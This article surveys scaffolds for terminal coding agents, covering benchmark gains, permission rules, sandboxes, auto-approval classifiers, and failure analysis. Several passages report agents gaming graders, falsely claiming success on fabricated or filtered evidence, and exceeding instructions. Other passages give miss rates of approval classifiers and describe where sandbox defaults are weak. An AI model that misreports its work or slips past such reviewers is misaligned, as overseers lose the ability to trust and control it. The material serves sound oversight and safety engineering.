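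The scripted reset may be more useful to someone building a scaffold. It closed about 34 to 60 per cent of the gap between the stop-and-report agent and the specialised one, even though the game description already included instructions on when to reset. If a rule has an exact trigger, code can apply it every time, whereas a model may fail to. By the same reasoning, a scaffold that runs the linter after each change would be better than a prompt that tells the model to run it.

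Giving a model more relevant experience doesn't always help. When Rodionov had the agents solve seven tutorial mazes before the final one, GPT-5.5 did worse on the final maze at both effort settings. GPT-5.6 Sol did better at xhigh effort and had mixed results at max. Adding lessons from earlier runs to a prompt is therefore also worth testing.

### Checks between stages

*StateM* (Qin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) went further and divided the whole run into stages, such as planning, implementation, verification and repair. A runbook file lists the permitted moves between stages, the instructions for each stage and the checks for leaving it. The model works freely within a stage and uses a command to request a move. If a check fails, the run stays in the current stage and the model can see which condition it missed. Some checks run a program, while others only require the model to confirm that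 it has done something, which is much weaker evidence.

One Terminal-Bench task is to set up a web server that publishes files from a Git repository. GPT-5.5 could configure each component but failed all five attempts in the ordinary Codex scaffold. It passed all five with StateM, which required it to copy the repository, commit a change, push it and fetch the resulting page before finishing.

On the full benchmark, GPT-5.5 scored 92.1 per cent with StateM, compared with 83.1 per cent in a public Codex result. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.3 per cent, compared with 84.9 per cent. Qin and colleagues agree that four of Sol's successes should not count, which lowers its score to 94.4 per cent. Removing every run that reviewers flagged for possibly exploiting the grading gives 93.3 per cent. Sol still beats its baseline after either correction, but the baselines are published results, not new runs under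 matched conditions.

The bigger problem is that the researchers developed the runbook on the same 89 tasks. They did not let it use task names or hidden tests, but feedback from the benchmark still affected it. On DNA insertion tasks, for example, the runbook could lead the model to choose a position by the grader's convention, which the task description doesn't mention.

Gains were much smaller on unseen tasks. On BusinessBench, a collection of mostly business workflows, runbooks for each type of task raised GPT-5.6 Luna's score by 5.6 points on the development tasks. On held-out tasks the gain was 0.6 or 1.3 points, depending on how the researchers averaged it. Two types of task together improved by about ten points, but code refactoring and stock management got worse. The refactoring runbook had led the agent to spend too much effort on compatibility checks. A shorter version improved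 results on the development tasks but not on the held-out ones.

*Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* shows the same danger when an agent improves a scaffold. Claude Code raised the score of a Terminal-Bench 2.0 scaffold by 16.7 points on 36 development tasks, but by only 1.9 points, or one task, on the other 53.

### What GPT-6 Astra gained from a different scaffold

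Stronger models might make all such additions unnecessary, but what the scaffold preserves between calls still matters a great deal to the strongest models. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, compares two scaffolds. The standard one carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The other, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between calls and compacts long conversations, using features OpenAI designed for its models.

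At maximum reasoning effort, Astra scored 62.7 per cent for about $26,000 in the standard scaffold and 98.6 per cent for about $17,000 with the adapter. Its best result with the adapter was 99.9 per cent, at high effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the adapter when reasoning effort was set to none. That is 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort in the standard scaffold.

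OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives a likely explanation, based on results from an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official scaffold at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again. The scaffold also discarded the oldest moves once the history became too long. Keeping the reasoning and compacting the history instead of discarding old moves raised the score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent and cut output tokens to about a sixth. OpenAI made the two changes one after the other and reports an improvement from each, but it published scores only for the two combined, so how much each contributed is unclear. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in recommending its own API.

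This need not contradict Nguyen and colleagues, whose rules did better than summaries. A coding agent can reread a file or rerun a test, but an ARC-AGI-3 agent can't return to an earlier board without a penalty, so losing its conclusions does much more harm. Terminal work falls somewhere in between when commands take hours or make permanent changes.

The practical lesson for a bash-only scaffold is to check whether its loop passes back everything the provider allows. A loop that stores only the visible text and commands may discard reasoning the model could have used at the next step. With OpenAI's current API, the builder can keep that reasoning by sending the identifier of the previous response. This ties the run to one provider's hidden record, a drawback for anyone who wants to read or replay the run. ARC-AGI-3 does not directly measure the benefit on terminal tasks.

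### Better procedure or more computation

An addition to the scaffold can raise the score by helping the model work better or by making it work longer. If the model is only working longer, a builder may get the same gain by raising the reasoning effort or the step limit, with no new part to maintain.

The Provider Adapter is the clearest case of a better procedure, since Astra scored higher for less money. Planning also saved computation with the two strongest models, but it made the 30B model's runs much longer. That model needed something to keep it working, and a message such as "You haven't edited any files yet" might have been enough.

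Rodionov can't separate the two explanations, because the agents that scored higher also cost more in every ARC-AGI-3 comparison. Success can itself increase cost, since an agent that finishes one level goes on to play the next. The results for GPT-5.6 Sol at xhigh effort suggest that extra spending doesn't explain the whole gain, because stop-and-report added 6.5 points and raised the cost by only 2 per cent. But at max effort, the baseline without either addition scored 89.6 per cent, which was better than xhigh effort with both stop-and-report and the scripted reset, and it cost slightly less.

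Repeated attempts are another useful comparison. Nguyen and colleagues found that three attempts at each Terminal-Bench task with their shortened history gained 10.5 points for 1.9 times the cost of one full-history run, so an addition that doubles the cost should gain at least as much. Outside a benchmark, however, someone still has to choose the right attempt.

### When to add a part and when to remove it

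A builder should add a part only after finding the failure it addresses in several transcripts. The part is worth keeping if it reduces that failure on tasks the builder didn't use to design it, and if spending the same extra money on the plain loop wouldn't work as well. A part meant only to save money should leave the success rate roughly unchanged. As with predefined tools, a test on 20 tasks will detect only large effects.

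Each part should have its own switch, and the scaffold should log how often each part acts. If runs never reach the threshold for summarising, the builder can replace the summariser with a clear error message for the rare overflow. If the model never calls a recall tool, the tool only takes up space in the prompt. A repetition detector may also act rarely, but it can stay because it takes little compute and one endless run can be expensive.

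When a new model arrives, the builder should rerun the same unseen tasks with each part switched off in turn, starting with the parts that prescribe how the model works. The builder should remove any part that no longer improves success or lowers cost. The builder also needs to repeat the test after switching to another company's model, even one of similar ability. The StateM runbook developed with GPT-5.5 raised GPT-5.6 Luna's score by 8.7 points but lowered DeepSeek-V4 Flash's from 82.7 to 82.0 per cent. Qin and colleagues then spent $37 adapting the runbook to DeepSeek's failures, which raised its score to 88.1 per cent on the same benchmark they used for the adaptation.

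## Limiting what the agent may do without asking

Plans, summaries and reminders affect whether an agent finishes its task, while limits on its actions affect how much damage it can do along the way. A benchmark that tests only the final files doesn't measure the benefit of those limits.

An agent's abilities depend on the user account that runs its commands and on the files, network addresses and passwords that account can reach. Permission rules determine whether the scaffold allows an action, refuses it or asks a person first. OpenAI's Codex has separate settings for these two kinds of limit. The sandbox mode determines what a command can technically access, and the approval policy determines when Codex must stop and ask.

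A scaffold can be strict about asking for approval and lax about isolation, or the reverse. In a sealed container with nothing valuable in it, an agent can do little harm even if it never asks. Without that isolation, a tired user can still approve a command that wipes the disk, even if the agent asks before every command.

### Five requests, as typed calls and as shell commands

A predefined tool has named arguments, so a rule can refer to them. The call `read_file(path="src/dates.py")` can only read, and a single rule can allow all such calls for files within the project. The call `bash(command="...")` has one main argument, which can contain any command the user account can run. The scaffold must either interpret that string before running it or limit what the resulting process can reach.

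The table shows reasonable rules for five common requests.

| Request | Rule for a typed call | Rule for a shell command | Limit outside the command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a file | Allow any path in the project | Allow commands that only read | Keep secret files out of the account's reach |
| Run the tests | Allow the fixed test command | Allow that exact command | No network access and no credentials |
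| Install a package | Allow versions the project already lists | Ask each time | Network access to an approved package index only |
| Delete a directory | Allow build folders, ask about the rest | Ask each time | No write access outside the workspace, plus a backup |
| Push code | Allow one repository and branch | Ask each time | Branch protection on the server |

Typed calls help most with reading and deleting, because the scaffold can judge those requests mostly by their paths. They help much less with running tests. A test is a program, and the agent may have just edited it or the code it loads, so a `run_tests` tool with no arguments can still do whatever the account can do. Installing a package raises the same problem, since many packages run their own code during installation. Both test runs and installations therefore need protection from outside the call.

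A shell command may refer to the files it deletes through a variable whose value the scaffold doesn't know. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's automatic reviewer blocks a forced deletion like this if it can't determine the target, and the agent can try again with the full path written out. A sandbox protects everything outside the workspace but not uncommitted work inside it, which can be protected by committing or copying it before the run.

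A push affects another machine, and a sandbox that permits traffic to the code host lets bad pushes through along with good ones. For the cloud version of Claude Code, Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a proxy that holds the real access token outside the sandbox. The proxy attaches the token only after checking, for example, that the push goes to the configured branch. These checks work however the agent phrases the command.

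### Three gates for file tools

Fan and colleagues put three gates in front of the actions that read or change the workspace. For a file tool, they work roughly like this:

```
def run_file_tool(call):
    path = resolve(call.path)                 # follows links
    if not inside(path, project_root):
        return "Refused: outside the project."
    if call.changes_file and exists(path):
        if seen.get(path) != hash_of(path):
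            return "Refused: read the current version first."
    decision = permission(call.name, path)    # allow, ask or deny
    if decision == "ask":
        decision = ask_person(call)
    if decision != "allow":
        return "Refused by a permission rule."
    return execute(call)
```

The path guard resolves links in a path before checking it, so a link inside the project can't take a file tool outside. The read-before-write check blocks changes to an existing file that the model hasn't read in the current session. It also compares a hash, a short fingerprint of the file's contents, to detect changes another program has made since that read. The permission layer then allows the action, denies it or prompts the user for approval.

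The read-before-write check doesn't cover edits made through bash, so the model can use bash to overwrite a file it has never opened or one that a colleague has just changed. A path guard is also much less useful for bash. It can check the folder where a command starts, because the bash tool in this scaffold takes that as a separate argument, but the paths the command uses are harder to check because they are inside the command string. The permission layer still applies to bash, but it has to evaluate a whole command instead of a tool name and a path.

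A builder of a bash-only scaffold can replace part of this protection by giving the agent its own copy of the repository. If a colleague changes the same lines, version control will report the conflict when someone merges the agent's work.

### Rules that match the text of a command

Mini-SWE-agent leaves the interpretation to a person. Its command-line program has three modes. In `confirm` mode, the model proposes a command and the user approves or rejects it. In `yolo` mode, the scaffold runs each command immediately, and in `human` mode, the user types the commands. Confirming works well enough for the five-command bug fix described earlier, but reviewing each command in a run of a hundred takes a lot of effort.

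Claude Code interprets much of the command itself. According to Anthropic, it splits a compound command at separators such as `&&` and runs it without asking only if it can approve every part. It has a built-in list of read-only commands, such as `ls` and `grep`, and it normally asks the user about commands it can't parse. It checks the user's deny rules first, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, so if one rule denies all commands for Amazon's cloud, another can't make an exception for listing files there.

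These rules match a command's text, and differently written commands can run the same program, so Anthropic doesn't regard a rule against a command as a security boundary around the program. Rules about files cover Claude Code's file tools and the file commands it recognises in bash, but not scripts that open files themselves. Broad allow rules carry the most risk. For example, a rule that allows every `python` command lets the agent run any Python code.

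So a text rule is useful for stopping common mistakes and deciding when to ask, but it isn't enough on its own to protect valuable data that the shell can reach.

### What a sandbox limits

A sandbox restricts a command however it is worded, because the operating system applies the limits to the running process and every process it starts. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* explains that, by default, sandboxed commands in Claude Code can write only to the working folder, and their network traffic goes through a proxy with no pre-approved domains. Codex also starts with network access turned off, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

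File and network limits depend on each other. Without a network limit, an agent under an attacker's influence could send private keys to an outside server, and without a file limit, it could change the system in ways that restore its network access.

Some of Claude Code's documented defaults favour convenience. Sandboxed commands can read nearly the whole computer, including the folders where people usually keep cloud and SSH keys. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without it. If a command fails because of the sandbox, the model can request to rerun it outside the sandbox, which normally requires approval. Users can change all of these defaults.

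This sandbox covers shell commands only. Claude Code's file tools and extensions run outside it, so Anthropic considers it insufficient for fully unattended runs and recommends running the whole agent in a container or virtual machine. A bash-only scaffold leaves less outside the sandbox, because every action on the workspace is a shell command. For example, mini-SWE-agent can run all its commands in a Docker container while keeping the agent loop and the model provider's API key outside.

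OpenAI applies similar limits to its own use of Codex. It requires the sandbox, and its network policy allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

Sandboxing also reduces interruptions, because the scaffold doesn't have to ask about commands that can't reach outside the sandbox. Anthropic reported in 2025 that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84 per cent in internal use. The company describes the reduction as safe but did not publish a figure for harmful actions.

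### When the sandbox is the only barrier

Permission rules are unusually hard to apply to a cybersecurity test, which measures how well a model can attack computer systems. A rule against attacks would make the test pointless, and a reviewer who compares each command with the task might approve attack commands because the task calls for them. That leaves only the sandbox to confine the attacks to practice targets.

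Ordinary coding work carries less risk, but it can also depend on the enclosure if the agent has an unrestricted shell and nobody approves its commands. The operator should therefore test the enclosure before an unattended run, and again whenever the configuration changes, by sending a harmless request to an address that should be unreachable and trying to write to a closed folder. If either attempt succeeds, the run shouldn't start.

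### Letting a second model approve

Claude Code and Codex can both use another model, instead of a person, to approve actions. Anthropic calls this auto mode in Claude Code and has made it the default for interactive terminal sessions. The scaffold first applies the user's rules, then approves most read-only actions and edits in the working folder. The second model, called a classifier, reviews nearly everything else, including most shell commands, and decides what to block.

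Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that originally received the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its commands. This kept the agent's explanations from swaying the decision and kept hostile text in a file from influencing it directly. However, the classifier's input sometimes didn't show where the agent had got a detail, such as the number of a job it was trying to cancel.

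The review had two stages, the first of which was a quick yes-or-no decision that favoured blocking and stopped 8.5 per cent of harmless actions. The model then reconsidered the blocked actions with more reasoning, which reduced that share to 0.4 per cent. But the second stage also allowed some dangerous actions that the first had blocked. Among real cases where an agent had gone beyond its instructions, the share missed rose from 6.6 to 17 per cent.

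Codex's equivalent, Auto-review, has a narrower job. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the agent stays in the same sandbox with the same limits, and the reviewer decides only on requests to cross them. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate this with 10,000 actions from internal use at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, and the other 720 would each have interrupted the user under manual approval. Auto-review approved 713 of the 720 and refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

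Both companies have published error rates.

| Reviewer | Test cases | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code auto mode | 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
| Claude Code auto mode | 52 real actions that went beyond instructions | Missed 17% |
| Claude Code auto mode | 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Missed 5.7% |
| Codex Auto-review | Real requests to leave the sandbox that users had approved | Refused 0.9% |
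| Codex Auto-review | Synthetic actions that went beyond instructions | Missed 9.7% |
| Codex Auto-review | Synthetic attacks through hostile text | Missed 0.7% |

These figures can't be used to rank the products, because each company chose its own cases. Anthropic's 17 per cent comes from about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9 and 30 per cent. OpenAI's 0.7 per cent covers three types of attack. The share of misses was 9.8 per cent when destructive deletions and tampering were included, though Trębacz and colleagues considered most of those cases too minor to block.

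The false alarms are tolerable because the agent can usually carry on. With a false alarm rate of 0.4 per cent, a run of 100 harmless actions would have about a one in three chance of at least one wrongful block, if the errors were independent. Both products return the refusal to the agent so that it can look for another way, instead of stopping the run. Auto mode goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in total.

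The misses are more worrying. In most of those Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. A user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. If one run in 100 contained an action like this, 1,000 runs would contain ten, and a classifier that missed 17 per cent would let one or two through on average. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the action can affect.

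Which actions get reviewed also matters. Auto-review doesn't examine what happens inside the sandbox, so it can't protect uncommitted work there. Auto mode reviews most shell commands wherever they run, but Anthropic doesn't require a sandbox for it. Without one, a harmful command that gets past review can do anything the user's account can.

A reviewer's policy can also change without the user doing anything. Anthropic's engineering post listed pushing directly to the main branch among the actions auto mode blocked. The current documentation lists pushes among the allowed actions, subject to checks on their content, for any ordinary branch of the working repository, including the default one. A team that wants a person to see every push should write its own rule that makes the agent ask first.

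A request in the conversation, such as "don't push until I've reviewed this", is a weaker safeguard than a deny rule, which applies however much the history is shortened. While the message remains in the history, the classifier treats it as a reason to block. If the scaffold summarises the older steps and leaves the request out, the restriction is lost.

### Approval fatigue and the value of a person

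Anthropic's earlier post reports that users accepted 93 per cent of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the figure as 97 per cent. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because if one prompt in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9 per cent.

Anthropic's controlled experiment is better evidence. The company recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and approving it had no harmful effect. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused. Testers refused about 17 per cent of these commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent).

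Having testers click through prompts added almost nothing to auto mode's automatic check. Testers refused only six commands that auto mode allowed, while auto mode blocked 800 that testers approved. Requiring both to approve would have stopped 943 commands, six more than auto mode alone, and 110 would still have passed.

The testers weren't working on their own code, however, and developers might look harder at a command that could delete their own work. Anthropic also chose the commands and has a commercial interest in agents that run for longer. The experiment shows that approval prompts are a poor safeguard in a long, routine session, but it doesn't show that a careful engineer making one important decision would do as badly. Anthropic still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

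Its other comparisons are less convincing. Among sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The comparison also relies on another model's grading of the harm.

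In a test by the company Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attacks through hostile text succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. This result mostly reflects the models' own resistance, because only 0.09 per cent of attacks succeeded on average even when Anthropic's latest models ran without permission checks.

Too many prompts can also lead people to remove the checks. As of June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some bash commands. Anthropic reports that 5 per cent allowed any shell command and another 43 per cent allowed an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. These appear to be shares of all users, in which case almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Trębacz and colleagues also found that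 a sizeable minority of users at OpenAI allowed every command beginning with `python`.

People are more critical of plans. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents for approval. Many of those rejections probably concern design and not safety, but they suggest that people do read a question when it is infrequent and they have an opinion about the answer. It makes sense to ask a person to approve plans, pushes and deployments, and to run tests in the sandbox without asking.

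### How long agents run unattended

Anthropic has measured how long Claude Code works in one turn, from a user's message until the agent next stops. The median was about 45 seconds and barely changed between October 2025 and January 2026. Over the same period, the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. These measurements are from before auto mode became the default, a change Anthropic intended to allow longer runs.

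People supervise agents differently as they gain experience. According to a jc-aiwiki summary of the study, new users approved all actions automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 or more sessions did so in over 40 per cent. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5 to about 9 per cent of turns. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* interprets this as a shift from reviewing each action to intervening when necessary.

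Interrupting the agent is a sensible way to supervise edits in a repository, where the user can undo a bad change. It is much less suitable for a deletion or a message to another system, because the interruption usually comes after the command has run. Someone who plans to supervise this way should first make sure the agent can't take irreversible steps without asking.

### Settings for three situations

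| | Disposable container | Developer's laptop | Production system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | A copy of the project | Writes to the project only, secrets unreadable | Read-only access |
| Network | Off, or a short list of addresses | Approved domains | Only the services the task needs |
| Credentials | None of lasting value | Outside the sandbox | Temporary and narrow |
| Runs unasked | Everything | Commands inside the sandbox | Listed diagnostic commands |
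| A person checks | The final patch | Pushes and requests to leave the sandbox | Every change |

In a disposable container, the agent can run without approvals, using mini-SWE-agent's `yolo` mode or the equivalent. The container should run without administrator rights, and the operator should test its limits before starting the agent. Any permitted network route can leak whatever the agent can read, so the container shouldn't hold private data that the task doesn't need. Afterwards, the operator copies out the patch, reviews it and deletes the container.

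The following Claude Code settings are for a developer's laptop. They turn on the sandbox, stop Claude Code from starting without it, and remove the option of rerunning a command outside the sandbox. They also hide two common locations for keys and require approval for ordinary push commands.

```
{
  "permissions": {
    "ask": ["Bash(git push *)"],
    "deny": ["Read(./.env)"]
  },
  "sandbox": {
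    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false,
    "filesystem": {"denyRead": ["~/.aws", "~/.ssh"]}
  }
}
```

Claude Code adds the file named in the deny rule to the sandbox's limits, so the operating system also enforces that rule for sandboxed commands. The developer may have to push from a separate terminal because the SSH keys are hidden. A similar starting point in Codex is the `workspace-write` sandbox with network access off and approval set to `on-request`. Automatic review can handle the remaining approval prompts, but rules should still send pushes and other lasting changes to a person.

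A sandbox helps less when the agent works on a production system, because the task may require changing something outside the sandbox. The agent should investigate with read-only credentials and prepare a change that a person reviews and applies through the normal deployment process. Claude Code's `dontAsk` mode suits automated jobs of this kind because it refuses any action that would otherwise need approval. The server should enforce its own limits on who can deploy or change a protected branch.

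If an agent has to change production directly, a person should approve each change after seeing its exact target and how to undo it. These approval sessions should be short, because Anthropic's testers caught few dangerous commands after 50 prompts.

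## How runs fail and how late it shows

An agent can obey every permission rule and still produce the wrong result, and often nothing looks wrong until long after the mistake. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) measured that delay for seven models, each running in mini-SWE-agent, OpenHands and Terminus 2.

They took about 71 per cent of the runs from an earlier public collection and produced the rest themselves. The version of Terminal-Bench they used had 240 tasks, and they kept the 89 that had runs from all 21 combinations of model and scaffold. After they dropped a few broken runs, 1,794 remained, of which 1,184 had failed. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, then two people independently read each failed run in full, checked the model's evidence and settled the final labels.

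### Three moments in a failed run

The decisive error is the mistake that, in hindsight, determined the failure. Mistakes the agent later corrected don't count. In half of the failed runs, the agent had made the decisive error by step 7.

Lock-in is the point after which the annotators saw no correct recovery. The median was about step 12.

The first visible sign, meaning the first output that shows something has gone wrong, came at a median of about step 16, though some runs never showed one. Since the median failed run lasted 27 steps, a typical agent spent most of its run building on an earlier error.

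Runs varied widely around these medians. The median gap within a run between the decisive error and lock-in was only one step. In 39 per cent of failed runs there was no gap, while in 239 runs the agent had more than ten steps in which it could still have recovered.

The annotators knew how each run had ended, but someone watching at step 12 would not. Lock-in also describes what happened in one particular run, and nobody restarted the agents from that step to see whether they could still have succeeded.

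### A change of folder that went nowhere

In one of the study's examples, GPT-5, running in Terminus 2, had to build a website inside a Git repository and commit it.

```
step 2      REPO_DIR=$(dirname "$(find . -name .git | head -1)"); cd "$REPO_DIR"
            (no output)
step 6      git branch --show-current; git checkout -b main
            (no output)
steps 7-22  writes the pages of the site, with no errors
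step 23     git add -A
            fatal: not a git repository
```

The `cd` in step 2 didn't take the agent into the repository. The agent's decisive error was reading the empty output as success. By step 6 it was locked into the wrong folder, where it built the whole site. The error message came 17 steps after lock-in.

The command may have shown nothing because it succeeded. If `find` finds no repository, `dirname` returns a single dot, which stands for the current folder, and `cd .` exits with code 0. A scaffold that reports exit codes would then not have exposed the mistake, but one that prints the current folder might have. The lack of an error at step 6 is harder to explain, because Git normally prints one outside a repository. If the agent's screen did show one, the failure was visible much earlier than the label indicates.

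### Why the decisive errors happened

In 57.9 per cent of failed runs, the agent had the information it needed but ignored, forgot or misread it. The most common error of this kind was acting on an unverified assumption, which caused 30.7 per cent of all failures. Neglecting a stated requirement caused another 14.9 per cent.

Lack of skill accounted for 32.8 per cent of failures. In most of these, the model didn't know enough about the subject or the software, but in 8.8 per cent of failures it had a reasonable plan and carried it out badly. Almost all of the remaining 9.4 per cent came from obstacles in the environment.

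In one mini-SWE-agent run, Gemini 2.5 Pro acted on an assumption that the evidence contradicted. Its task was to set up a shared directory at `/srv/shared`. It tried `sudo`, which runs a command as administrator, and got an error saying that `sudo` was not found. It then ran `mkdir -p /srv/shared && sudo groupadd research`, got the same error, and concluded that it lacked permission to create the directory. But the command after `&&` runs only if the one before it succeeds, so the error from `sudo` meant that `mkdir` had created the directory. The agent was already running as administrator and didn't need `sudo`. It built the shared directory under its home folder instead, and its final check passed because it checked that folder.

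One could also call this a lack of knowledge about `sudo`, so the boundary between the first two categories is not sharp. The annotators agreed well on causes, but both started from the same model-written draft, which probably raised their agreement. Misused information was still the largest category in all 21 combinations, accounting for 44 to 80 per cent of failures.

Newer models have similar weaknesses. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) used GPT-5 to classify failed runs by GLM-5.2 and two models with 9 billion parameters. The most common problems for all three included repeating steps, disobeying the specification and verifying work poorly, and the small models had these problems more often. The best systems now solve 87.4 per cent of Terminal-Bench 2.1, so they fail much less often than the models in the older study. *Blind Spots* doesn't examine how those systems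 fail.

### What agents do once a run is lost

Zhao and colleagues sorted the failed runs by the agent's main behaviour after lock-in. The third column shows each behaviour's share of all steps agents took after that point.

| Main behaviour after lock-in | Share of failed runs | Share of wasted steps | Median steps left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up quickly | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Repairs the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
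| Repeats the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Runs checks that can't change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Claims success on fabricated evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

In 39 per cent of failed runs, the agent repaired the wrong problem or repeated itself, but these runs wasted 68 per cent of the steps. The repetition detector described earlier would miss most of the runs with wrong repairs, because each repair is a different command.

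In 71 per cent of successful runs, the agent recovered from at least one error, typically in five steps. Failed attempts at recovery lasted a median of 12 steps. Error signals appeared about equally often in successful and failed runs (74 and 72 per cent). Agents responded to at least one signal in 92 per cent of successful runs, but only 37 per cent of failed runs had a response before lock-in.

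That last difference probably overstates the effect of paying attention. A successful run has no lock-in, so the agent has the whole run to respond, while in a typical failed run only the first dozen steps count.

### Claims of success that the record contradicts

In 26 per cent of failed runs, the agent claimed success on fabricated evidence. The table gives 15 per cent because it counts only runs where this was the main behaviour. In 84 per cent of cases the fabrication began at or after lock-in, so it was usually a response to failure rather than its cause.

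An agent can also falsely claim success without inventing anything. On AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps, *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports that agents falsely claimed success in 75.8 per cent of failures, counting only agents that explicitly signal completion. Language models acting as judges often accepted these claims because they took long, complex sequences of actions as evidence of success.

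The problem also occurs outside benchmarks. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked 435 reports that agents had written in real coding sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37 per cent. In one session, the agent ran a code checker called Biome and kept only the output lines containing "Checked". The remaining line gave the number of files checked, and the agent reported that everything was clean. A later check found a formatting error. A bash-only agent constantly filters output to save tokens, so it can easily miss a failure this way.

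Agents' admissions of failure seem more reliable than their claims of completion. *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests whether models can build and improve other agents, compared the models' final reports with their recorded actions. Nine reports contradicted the record, all of which claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion contradicted it. One of the nine came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which vouched for a final file that differed from every version it had run.

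Asking a weak model to judge its own work may not help. In one example from *Blind Spots*, Qwen3.5-9B attempted a task 32 times and succeeded once, but rated 31 of the attempts as successful. GLM-5.2 picked out the successful attempt from the same 32.

### Pass rates in three scaffolds

The table shows the share of the 89 tasks that each combination in *Failure as a Process* solved.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | OpenHands | Terminus 2 |
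|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 34% | 45% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 35% | 35% | 40% |
| Devstral 2 | 36% | 31% | 41% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 27% | 35% | 43% |
| Kimi K2 Instruct | 33% | 31% | 33% |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 29% | 31% | 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19% | 30% | 40% |

No scaffold was best for every model. Terminus 2 scored highest with four models and tied with mini-SWE-agent on Kimi K2, while OpenHands scored highest with GPT-5 and Qwen3 Coder. With 89 tasks, a score around 35 per cent has a standard error of about five points, so many of these gaps could be due to chance.

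The two largest gaps in this table, 21 points for Gemini and 16 for DeepSeek, are both between mini-SWE-agent and Terminus 2. Neither scaffold has predefined tools, and OpenHands, which has many, falls between them on average. So something other than the presence of predefined tools must cause these gaps. Mini-SWE-agent and Terminus 2 differ in how they run commands, in their prompts and in how they present output, and the study can't separate the effects of these differences.

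The researchers also excluded runs that timed out or ended abnormally. If one scaffold had more of these than another, the exclusion could have changed the comparison. Most of the models date from 2025, so the table is a poor guide to which scaffold suits a current model.

### Trying to catch a failure in progress

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether a monitor could recognise a lost run while it was still going. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the beginning of a run, without the outcome, and asked whether the run had already passed lock-in. The test used 2,659 such beginnings from 300 failed and 300 successful runs.

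The monitor's alarms were right 82 per cent of the time, but it caught only 18.2 per cent of the lost runs when given just the task's name, and 28.8 per cent when also given the main requirements. Its median warning time before lock-in was zero, partly because the test asked whether the run was already lost. Even so, very few alarms came early enough to prevent a failure.

Knowing the requirements helped the monitor most when the agent had ignored one. The monitor's recall, the share of lost runs it caught, rose from 3 to 22 per cent for those failures and from 15 to 32 per cent for false assumptions. It rose only from 38 to 42 per cent for obstacles in the environment, because these already showed in the agent's behaviour.

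The 82 per cent would fall with a better agent. Suppose one run in ten is past recovery when the monitor checks it. If the monitor catches 28.8 per cent of those runs and wrongly flags 3 per cent of the others, which is about the rate the researchers saw early in successful runs, nearly half of its alarms are false.

In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor with only 0.6 billion parameters to stop runs that are likely to fail. They trained it on mini-SWE-agent runs from 350 SWE-bench Verified tasks and tested it on 100 others. Its input is the issue and the latest eight steps. At a setting expected to wrongly stop about 5 per cent of the runs that would have succeeded, it saved 14.6 to 20.4 per cent of all tokens across four models.

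This monitor makes no decision in the first 20 steps, and most of the terminal agents above had made their decisive error by then. It is therefore better at limiting waste than at preventing mistakes. It also learned from runs on the same benchmark whose outcomes were known, and someone starting on a new kind of work won't have such runs.

The researchers also restarted the stopped runs. With a more sensitive setting, which would interrupt about a quarter of successful runs, Qwen3.6-27B's success rate rose from 66.6 to 71.8 per cent when the new run could inspect and reuse the old edits, but only to 66.8 per cent when it started without them. So a failing run can still contain useful work, even if the agent that produced it can no longer finish the job.

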